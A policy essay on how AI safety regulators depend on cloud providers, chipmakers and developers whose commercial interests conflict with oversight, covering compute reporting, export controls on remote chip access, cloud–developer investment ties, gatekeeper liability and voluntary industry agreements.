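# Relying on companies whose interests conflict with AI safety

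## What AI safety rules ask of outside companies

Governments that try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer leave much of the work to private companies. A rule may target the developer of a powerful model or a foreign buyer of chips, but the firm that can apply it is often the one that rents out the computers or sold the chips. A company whose cooperation a safety rule needs is a partner of the regulator, whether or not the company is the source of the risk. The arrangement is awkward because the partner often loses money by having to question or turn away paying customers.

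A regulator that wants to know who is training a very large AI model may need to ask a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its data centres. Training is the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of data. It uses large amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which many developers rent rather than own. The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. From outside a data centre, the regulator sees only a building with a large electricity supply. The developer knows what it is training but may prefer not to disclose it. The cloud provider bills its customers for the chips they use, so it knows who has rented how many and for how long.

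Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out how conspicuous such a customer would be. Their yardstick was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It obliged developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single multiplication or addition. The number of operations open to a customer follows from four quantities:

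operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of use

Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run at 34% of peak performance would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then a leading AI chip. Using the H100's usual rating of about 10^15 operations per second gives closer to 40,000, so the figure is rough. Either way, very few customers rent that many chips, and a provider can identify them from its invoices. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, since a customer could have used the same compute for many small jobs.

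Invoices are the most trustworthy of the traces that a customer leaves. Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to sort the rest:

| Kind of data | Does the provider already hold it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
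| Power draw and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| The customer's code and training data | No, by design | – |

The provider can tell a good deal about how much computing a customer does, but less about who the customer really is. It can't tell what the model is learning without opening the customer's files.

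### Why regulators need partners

Besides knowledge, the state lacks control of the machines and the staff to watch every cluster. A regulator cannot halt a training run in a private data centre, but the provider controls the machines and can revoke a customer's access, as providers already do routinely. Other industries have long worked this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks check who their customers are and act to stop illicit transfers.

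Regulators can also reach many AI developers through a handful of computing providers, because one provider usually serves several developers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips located close together, and Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer companies that can supply this than there are banks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that monitoring by cloud providers misses developers who own their chips, and that no single provider can add up the usage of a customer who spreads work over several. Heim and colleagues argue that setting the reporting threshold just above today's models would partly solve the second problem. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, which would be slow, expensive and hard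 to hide.

Another doubt concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that capable open-weight models make control through the big cloud providers partly obsolete, because users can run them in so many places. This argument applies mainly to the use of models, since training one at the frontier still takes a cluster large enough to notice.

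### Regulator, intermediary and regulated party

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the two parties in most accounts of regulation, the regulator and the regulated party. The regulator sets the rule. The regulated party, which the paper calls the target, is the company or person whose conduct the rule is meant to change. The intermediary checks, records or enforces on the regulator's behalf. In the training case, the government is the regulator, the AI developer is the regulated party and the cloud provider is the intermediary. An intermediary that can stop misconduct by refusing its service is a gatekeeper.

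Abbott and colleagues list four things that an intermediary may offer: the capacity to do the work, expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those it deals with. In one of their examples, the US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors. A cloud provider has strong capacity and expertise, but its independence is doubtful because the regulated party pays it, and some providers have close financial ties to the developers they would have to watch.

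Payment by the regulated party is an old weakness of such schemes. In 2012 a fire struck a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Abbott and colleagues classify failures like this as capture, in which one party dominates another and keeps it from doing its job. The familiar case is an industry capturing its regulator, but a third-party intermediary makes other kinds possible. The regulated party can capture the intermediary, for instance by threatening to switch to a more lenient one. The intermediary can capture the regulator, because it understands the work better and the regulator comes to rely on its advice about what the rules should say. The regulator can also dominate the intermediary so thoroughly that nobody trusts the intermediary to be neutral any longer.

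In this model, intermediaries also tell the regulator where a rule is ambiguous or needlessly costly. This feedback is useful, but it gives intermediaries with their own interests a way to reshape the rule.

### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers, by which they mean any firms that supply processing power on this scale, including those that supply only themselves.

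The provider's first role is as a securer. It guards the building, the network and the machines, for example to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are in effect the model. Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary good practice stops opportunists but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. The provider has commercial reasons to maintain security, because clients want their secrets kept.

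The provider keeps records of who used which machines and when. If an AI system later causes financial loss or injury, investigators can use these records to trace it to its developer. Providers already keep most of them for billing, so the extra burden is small.

Verifying a developer's claims requires more of the provider. Suppose a developer declares that it used its chips to train several small models, each below the reporting threshold, rather than one large one. The provider would compare the declaration with the pattern of use, since large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy with little external network traffic. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI workloads from such patterns with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about that result. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types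 of hardware, and an error rate of one in twenty is high when each error may lead to a false report to a regulator. A customer with something to hide would also try to disguise the pattern.

The provider enforces the rules when it acts against a customer. It might refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of the planned training run. A provider can easily cut off an account, but it currently cannot block one particular model if it cannot inspect its customers' code.

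Heim and colleagues want verification and enforcement kept separate, because a government may order a provider to cut off a customer based on intelligence from elsewhere, and may use a different penalty for a violation that the provider found. Both roles set the provider against its own customer, which the first two roles mostly do not.

### Three kinds of partner

Regulators ask cloud providers, including neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips), to identify their large customers and, in some cases, to refuse them. Providers that comply could lose rental income and their reputation for discretion, which matters to customers in other countries.

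Chipmakers and their resellers are subject to export control, the branch of law that forbids selling certain goods abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. Since 2022, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. The government fears diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it, so it asks chip sellers to find out where their products end up and who uses them. The sellers may lose sales by refusing some buyers and by putting off honest ones who dislike the questions.

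A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for chips moved from China to its neighbours as a result. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to this remote access, so that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). The rule covers chip sellers as well as cloud providers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies. The data centre is both an intermediary that checks its customers and a regulated party that may need a licence of its own.

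Under a January rule on licensed chip sales to China, even the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

AI developers are the third kind. Regulators and the public ask them to let outside evaluators test their models or safeguards before or after release. A developer that agrees may lose time, trade secrets and, if the results are bad, a launch. Heim and colleagues found that without access to a customer's code or data, a cloud provider cannot tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test, so regulators cannot rely on cloud providers instead. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of their own safety tests but specified no method for verifying the reports. In outside testing, the evaluator serves as the intermediary, but it can do its work only if the developer gives it access.

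### How partners withhold cooperation

Open refusal is the easiest form to deal with because the regulator, or the next company in the chain, can see it. Under the November 2026 rule, if a foreign data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, the chip exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The data centre does not get the chips until then.

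A partner that fills in the forms but changes nothing that matters is harder to catch. Heim and colleagues foresee that a technology company training models in its own data centres could record the work as internal use and escape the rule because it has no "customer" to report. They would word the reporting duty to cover such firms. In a milder case, Abbott and colleagues note that inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less, and that the firms press regulators for rules that suit this approach.

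It is sometimes hard to tell whether a measure restricts much in practice. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November 2026, before the government's rule appeared, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That is a real limit, but it still allows 49% to come from Chinese companies, which in a large data centre could be a great deal of compute.

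Lobbying to weaken the rule is lawful and often public. BIS put the November rule into effect immediately and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. During that period, a chip seller can point out a real fault or ask for an exemption large enough to make the rule pointless, and the two kinds of comment may look similar.

Companies may have sound reasons to resist safety rules, and the most common is privacy. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' data except with permission, when the law requires it, or to keep the machines running. Foreign customers have reason to worry about what a US provider might hand to the US government, and the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large corporations, while privacy law mainly protects individuals. That reply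 works for a narrow rule, but not for the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have made US providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said the proposal would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and drive business away from American firms. A provider that objects on privacy grounds to checking everyone but accepts checks on its largest customers is probably sincere, while one that rejects both probably has other reasons too.

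Other objections concern the law itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed the bill, and then issued the rule without it. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies on such rules, but its doubt about BIS's authority is serious. The "toaster" article adds that BIS now considers renting these chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, though the 2023 rule did not expressly say so. A data centre that relied on the text has a fair grievance, and a regulator should not take it as a sign that the company will refuse to check its customers in future.

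## Finding where a partner's interests diverge

A regulator that waits for a company to object before asking what it stands to lose will have to guess at its motives. Much of the answer is available earlier, in company accounts and contracts. Five questions cover most of it, and they work for a chipmaker or an AI developer as well as for a cloud provider:

1. How much does the partner earn from the regulated party? Contracted future sales count as well as present ones, and so do unpaid bills.
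2. Does the partner own part of the regulated party, or take a share of its revenue?
3. Does it compete with the regulated party? A competitor may be too harsh as well as too lenient, and it may misuse what it learns while checking.
4. What would checking cost, in staff, delay and the goodwill of honest customers?
5. Where would a customer go if the partner refused it, and could the partner sell the same goods or services to somebody else?

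For a cloud provider, the answers feed into a rough sum:

loss from refusing a customer = profit forgone until someone else rents the machines + fall in the value of any stake + bills the customer never pays

A provider that has built data centres for a single developer and owns a quarter of that developer could lose a great deal by turning it away, while a small provider with a waiting list and no stake in its customers loses little. The regulator has to know how much a provider would lose before it can design a rule with a penalty large enough to outweigh that loss.

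### The money between clouds and developers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen many of the contracts between the largest clouds and their biggest AI customers. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The results appeared in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report with many passages blacked out. The staff were studying competition, not safety, but the same terms bear on whether a cloud would act against its partner. These were the publicly known figures in January 2025:

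| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invested by the cloud | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud services the developer agreed to buy | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| What the cloud received | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |

The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which FTC staff call circular spending. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal.

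Cloud providers also took a share of their partners' revenue, reportedly including what the developers earned by selling access to their models directly. A provider with this arrangement loses income when a developer postpones a model, even if customers would have used the model elsewhere. At least one contract also barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before it launched on the partner's cloud. A provider with such a contract would delay its own product if it held up a release on safety grounds.

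The staff made no finding of illegal conduct. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

The sums have since grown much larger. Microsoft reports its remaining performance obligation, which is what business customers have contracted to pay for services it hasn't yet delivered. According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, this rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December. Most of the increase probably came from OpenAI, which had agreed in October to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

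StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of Microsoft's earnings call, includes a question about OpenAI's 45% share of the backlog, or about $281 billion. Managers replied that the contracts were signed and ran for several years, and that the other 55% was spread over many industries and had grown by 28%. The total backlog has since risen to $677 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call for the quarter that ended in September 2026.

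OpenAI accounts for a much smaller share of Microsoft's current revenue. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reading of Microsoft's filing, reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, so OpenAI supplied at most 30% of it, and probably less, because the $10 billion also includes revenue-sharing payments that Microsoft did not list separately. At the end of the quarter, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past dealings, which is not additional revenue.

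The 45% matters more than the 11% for judging Microsoft's independence. Microsoft could absorb the loss of OpenAI's current payments, but it is buying machines to earn the later ones. It spent $45.2 billion on capital in the September quarter, about three-quarters of it on short-lived equipment such as chips. On the earlier call, about the December 2025 quarter, investors had asked whether such spending would pay off. According to StatementDog, managers replied that the risk was limited because customers on long contracts had already booked most of the chips. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, which holds the largest of those contracts, it would have to find other customers for the machines.

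Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. Besides its commitments to Amazon and Google, it announced in November 2025 that it would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, which would be just under 5% of Microsoft's backlog that December. Using three clouds makes a developer less important to each provider, but it also makes leaving any one of them easier.

### Owners who are also rivals

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025 and 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae. OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. Under an April 2026 agreement, the payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, even though OpenAI may now use other cloud providers. Microsoft therefore profits from OpenAI's growth even when another company supplies the computers.

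Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. When the FTC released its report, it pointed out that all three cloud companies in the study develop their own AI models. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that it was speeding up work on its own MAI models, which it sells beside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants MAI models to come close to the leading models within three to six months of those models' release.

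A cloud provider has a reason to be lenient with a developer it partly owns and strict with a rival, or even to use a safety check as a pretext for slowing the rival down. FTC staff raised a related worry, that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer might limit the computing it offers to others. So a regulator should look at how a provider treats different customers as well as how strict it is overall, because a provider that is lenient only with its partner could still look good on average.

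Through these ties, cloud providers also learn things about their partners that an ordinary provider would not. The providers in the FTC study had access to the specifications of unreleased or leading models, the methods behind them and confidential sales figures. One received weekly data on its partner's revenue. Under at least one partnership, the companies could place employees inside each other's teams, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. One provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

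The cloud provider that knows most about a new model may also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about it. A regulator could still use that knowledge by requiring providers to report what they learn as investors as well as what they learn from billing. The requirement would have to override the confidentiality terms in the partnership contract.

A company may answer that its investment staff and its cloud staff work separately. One cloud provider had said publicly that different teams negotiated the investment and the spending commitment. But FTC staff read the documents as suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. Before relying on such a separation, a regulator would want to know who can overrule the cloud team and whether anyone's bonus depends on the developer's success.

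### What refusal costs, and where customers go

How much checking costs depends on what the provider has to look for. A rule that covers only very large customers needs few extra staff, since billing records already show who they are. Checking the content of a training run would be far more expensive and would damage customers' trust far more.

Refusing a customer may cost a cloud provider less than the revenue that customer brings in. Demand for Azure still exceeded supply in September 2026, according to AlphaSense, so Microsoft could rent many of the machines to someone else. Before investing in its partner, one cloud provider in the FTC study similarly noted that if the partner ran out of money, it could recover its costs by reselling the equipment or using it internally.

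Cloud providers already turn away business for commercial reasons. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the company did not want demand for only one kind of service. He added that whenever Microsoft said no to some business, he felt better the next day. He was not talking about safety, but his remarks suggest that a large cloud provider can afford to refuse some customers.

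This comfort depends on chips being scarce. In late 2023 developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and a provider with more customers than it can serve can be selective. If data centres outgrow demand, the same provider will have idle machines and be much less willing to ask customers awkward questions. It would be prudent to answer the five questions for a year of weak demand as well as for the present one.

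A large developer cannot quickly leave its cloud provider. FTC staff describe spending commitments that tie it to one cloud, software fitted to that cloud's machines, and fees for moving data out. Competition officials see these barriers to switching as a possible harm, but they are partly useful to a safety regulator because a customer that cannot leave quickly has more reason to satisfy its provider's checks. A small customer with modest needs can move much faster.

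### When the developer owns the data centre

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Meta uses its computing power mainly for its own projects. In such companies, the developer and the compute provider are the same firm, which economists call vertical integration. This leaves no independent intermediary between the regulator and the regulated party, so the five questions do not apply.

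A company that runs AI projects in its own data centres can still do some of the provider's work. Its data centre staff know how many chips each project uses, and a law can require the company to keep those records and hand them over. The scheme that Heim and colleagues propose would cover such companies too. But the company would be verifying its own claims, and to enforce the rules it would have to cut off its own project. A regulator would need its own inspectors or an outside auditor for these tasks. It could also compare the company's records with those of its chip suppliers, who know how many chips they delivered.

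Cloud providers can also be partly integrated with the AI developers they supply. Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", and the people, computers and data to do so. At least some of the companies in the FTC study recognised that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, and also supplies its own computing for Gemini. A regulator could reasonably rely on Google to vet an unknown foreign customer, and perhaps to vet Anthropic if the regulator added spot checks, but not to vet Gemini.

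An examination of a partner's interests goes out of date quickly. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 and held an observer's seat on its board until 2024. By 2026, Microsoft had lost its exclusivity and owned a smaller share of OpenAI, but its contracted income from OpenAI had become far larger. An examination that was accurate in 2024 would not have covered most of these changes, so a regulator should repeat it at least yearly and after any large deal.

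### Interests that point the same way

Cloud providers also have good reasons to want some customers gone. A thief who uses a stolen account runs up bills that nobody will pay and frightens the account's real owner. A public scandal can drive away a provider's customers and staff. Even a stake in a developer gives a provider some reason to prevent a disaster, because it would lose money if the developer caused one. But that loss is limited to the value of the shares, and a serious accident could do much more damage to the public.

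The law gives companies another motive. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that environmental, employment, consumer protection and discrimination law, among other fields, already require large American companies to police third parties and hold the companies liable if they fail to. This contradicts the common belief that large firms can escape liability by outsourcing work. Many companies therefore already have duties similar to those of a cloud provider asked to vet its customers.

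Microsoft has acted on such motives at least twice. In July 2024 it discovered that a group was using keys stolen from paying customers to reach its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The group had written software to get round the safeguards and produce harmful images. Microsoft revoked the access it had identified. In December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, which allowed it to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members of the network had resold the access, and users had made intimate images of celebrities without the celebrities' consent.

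Microsoft's own monitoring triggered that action, and the company had almost no reason not to act, because the abusers were stealing from its customers and paying it nothing. The case is good evidence that a cloud provider can detect and respond to misuse, but weak evidence about what it would do when the misuse makes it money.

The second case did involve a paying customer, Israel's defence ministry. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Employees had been protesting for months against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. An earlier company review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, but after the report Microsoft opened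 another review with outside lawyers. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry.

Smith said that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records without opening the customer's files. This fits the view that billing data can reveal a lot, but Microsoft needed journalists to tell it where to look. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved the recordings out soon after the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the cut-off inconvenienced the customer more than it hindered it.

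### A conflict of interest is not proof of misconduct

A company has a structural conflict of interest when it would gain by doing its job badly. Accounts and contracts are enough to establish this. Showing that the conflict changed the company's conduct requires more evidence, such as a message in which a manager drops an inquiry to protect an investment. The evidence could also be a pattern, such as a provider suspending ordinary customers within days of a certain warning sign but leaving its partner alone for months after the same sign.

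The public record contains plenty of the first kind of evidence for the clouds, and I would not stretch it into the second.

The FTC staff describe no case in which a cloud provider overlooked a safety breach to protect its stake in a developer. But they were not looking for one, and providers have had few duties to check American developers. Microsoft's two cut-offs do not show how a provider would treat a company it partly owns, because Microsoft had no stake in the thieves or the military unit.

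A regulator deciding how far to rely on a partner can act on the structural conflict alone, without the proof of misconduct a court would need to punish someone, because it is choosing an arrangement rather than accusing anyone. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) counts financial dependence on clients among the well-recognised flaws of using law firms, investment banks and accountants as gatekeepers. Better evidence would also be fairly cheap to collect. A rule could require each provider to log every warning sign, how it responded and how long that took, and to mark the customers in which it holds a stake.

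### When to make a gatekeeper liable

If a partner's own motives are too weak, the law can punish it for letting misconduct through. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, the classic analysis of this approach, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He argued that it is likely to work only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter it.
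2. Gatekeepers lack adequate private incentives to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Cloud providers meet the condition that direct penalties are inadequate, but only for some customers. A foreign company that rents chips through a shell company, or a thief with a stolen key, may be beyond the reach of US courts. But OpenAI and Anthropic are well-known American companies with a great deal to lose, and a government can fine them directly. The main reason to involve their cloud providers is to detect violations, since a fine won't deter a developer that expects not to be caught. The case for involving them is also stronger when the harm is so large that the developer could never pay for it.

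Companies have a strong incentive of their own to stop thieves, as the Azure OpenAI case showed, so a legal duty would add little there. Their incentive to stop misuse is weakest when the customer pays well and the harm falls on third parties. The Israeli case is in between, because Microsoft acted, but only after bad publicity.

Reliable prevention is the hardest condition for cloud providers to satisfy. A provider can switch off an account in minutes, but the customer may move to a competitor or, if it is rich enough, build its own data centre. Few other providers have enough chips for the largest training runs, so a duty on all of them could work well there, but too many providers can run smaller jobs. The word "will" in Kraakman's condition also matters, because a cloud provider that owns part of a developer may be able to stop the developer but choose not to.

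Cloud providers can meet a duty at low cost if it concerns who a customer is and how much computing it uses. A duty that concerns what a model can do would be costly, because they could learn this only by intruding on the customer or through a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI.

Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, draws on the same literature and adds further tests, including whether gatekeeping costs less than direct enforcement and how a new gatekeeper would interact with existing ones. That interaction is a practical problem for AI, where a chip seller, a data centre operator and a cloud provider may all deal with the same customer. Tuch warns that several gatekeepers on one transaction can leave gaps between them, and that gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A cloud provider that had to pay for every harm its customers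 caused might refuse whole countries, or collect signed assurances that nobody reads. Liability for failing to make specified checks carries less of that risk, provided the law defines those checks clearly.

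## Choosing between a promise, a contract and a legal duty

Once a regulator knows what a partner company stands to lose, it has to decide how firmly to bind that company. The company can promise to cooperate, sign a contract or be required by law to cooperate. These three forms differ in what they cost to set up, who can enforce them and how they end, and many working schemes combine them.

A promise takes the least work to obtain. In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight commitments that the White House had set out in three pages, and eight more companies followed in September, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A law takes far more work. According to *Aspects of the Political Economy of VAs*, which covers voluntary agreements in energy and environmental policy, the main fight in ordinary regulation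 is over the legislation. A voluntary agreement normally avoids that fight. But as a rule nobody can sue over a broken public promise, although in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers. Journalists, employees and customers must do most of the enforcement, and the promise ends when the company changes its mind.

A contract takes longer to negotiate than a promise because each side wants something in return. Either party can sue over a breach, but outsiders usually can't. A court normally awards only what the party that sued has lost, which may be very little if the harm falls on the public. The parties can also amend the contract or overlook a breach without asking anyone else.

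A government can be a party to the contract. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a US commission looked for ways to make drilling companies safer. The commission pointed out in *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) that the oil under the outer continental shelf belongs to the American people. The government can therefore write conditions into its drilling leases, such as requiring companies to join an industry safety body. An agency that buys AI services could put similar conditions in its purchasing contracts.

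Legal duties are usually the hardest to create, though an agency that already has the power can act quickly, as BIS did in November 2026. The state can use fines or orders to stop work to enforce a duty against companies that never agreed to it. A legislature can repeal the duty, and a court can strike it down. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. Nobody revoked the White House commitments, so they formally outlasted that order.

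### Volunteering to avoid a law

Companies often make promises because they expect a law if they don't. Economists call the prospect of that stricter law a background threat. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled the bargain between a regulator and a polluter under such a threat, developing a working paper called *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). The company's side of the bargain comes down to a short sum:

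most the company will spend voluntarily = probability of the law × cost of complying with it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would make a cloud provider spend $100 million on checking its customers, and that the law has a 60% chance of passing if there is no voluntary agreement. The provider's expected loss is $60 million, so it will accept any voluntary programme that costs less than that. If choosing its own methods makes the same checks 20% cheaper, $60 million would pay for 75% of the checking that the law would have required.

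If the regulator refuses to bargain, it has a 60% chance of getting all the checking and a 40% chance of getting none, for an average of 60% of the checking. Both sides therefore gain from agreeing on any amount between 60% and 75%. Where they settle depends on who has more bargaining power.

If the probability of the law falls to 10%, the provider will spend at most $10 million, which pays for 12.5% of the checking, and the regulator can expect only 10% by waiting. Both sides still prefer an agreement, but it would require very little checking. Because companies would sign even an agreement this weak, a regulator shouldn't take a long list of signatories as evidence that a voluntary scheme is strong.

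Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can leave the environment either better or worse protected, depending partly on bargaining power and the size of the threat of legislation. In their model the company decides once, but in practice a company that nobody can sue for breaking its promise can reconsider it every year. If the threat fades after the company signs, it would probably cut the expensive parts first and keep the parts that pay for themselves.

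The company can also lobby to influence the threat of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) presents a model in which politics determines both how severe the law would be and how likely it is to pass. Money spent on lobbying may then save a company more than the same money spent on safety. The threat can also influence the company. Nvidia, for example, recently changed its position on chip controls under threat of law.

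Voluntary agreements are harder to rely on when the threat behind them applies to a whole industry, because each company would like the others to do the work. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that would face an emissions tax if it missed a shared target. They found that some firms would still have an incentive to take part, even though others would free ride. A regulator that relies on a voluntary scheme should therefore look closely at who has stayed out.

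### Responsible Care

The model covers companies that volunteer because they fear a law, but companies also volunteer to protect a shared reputation. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Polls in the United States showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

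In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to join. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no limits on how much a company could pollute. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on each other.

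King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

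The members were bigger and tended to work in dirtier lines of business, so comparing total emissions would have been unfair to them. King and Lenox instead weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made. They counted a plant as doing badly if it emitted more than predicted, and as improving if the excess shrank from one year to the next.

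Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, though unlikely to be due to chance. It was 0.045 a year, while one company's annual change typically differed from another's by about 0.4.

King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies that they had not measured. The gap was no longer statistically significant. However, this test can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members down, but they are more confident that it did not speed them up.

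They also found that the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme could have looked successful and a member could honestly have reported great progress. But the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990 and by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

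The study's statistical models explain only a small part of why some companies improved faster than others. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and they may have made progress in areas the data did not cover, such as accidents or how their customers handled chemicals. The oil spill commission viewed the programme more favourably, citing later analysis according to which executives of leading firms put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. They may well have done so, but the emissions data do not show an effect.

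The weakness also appeared outside the United States. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the main ones: poor performers join to hide among better companies, members make less effort once they have joined, and outsiders benefit from the improved reputation without joining.

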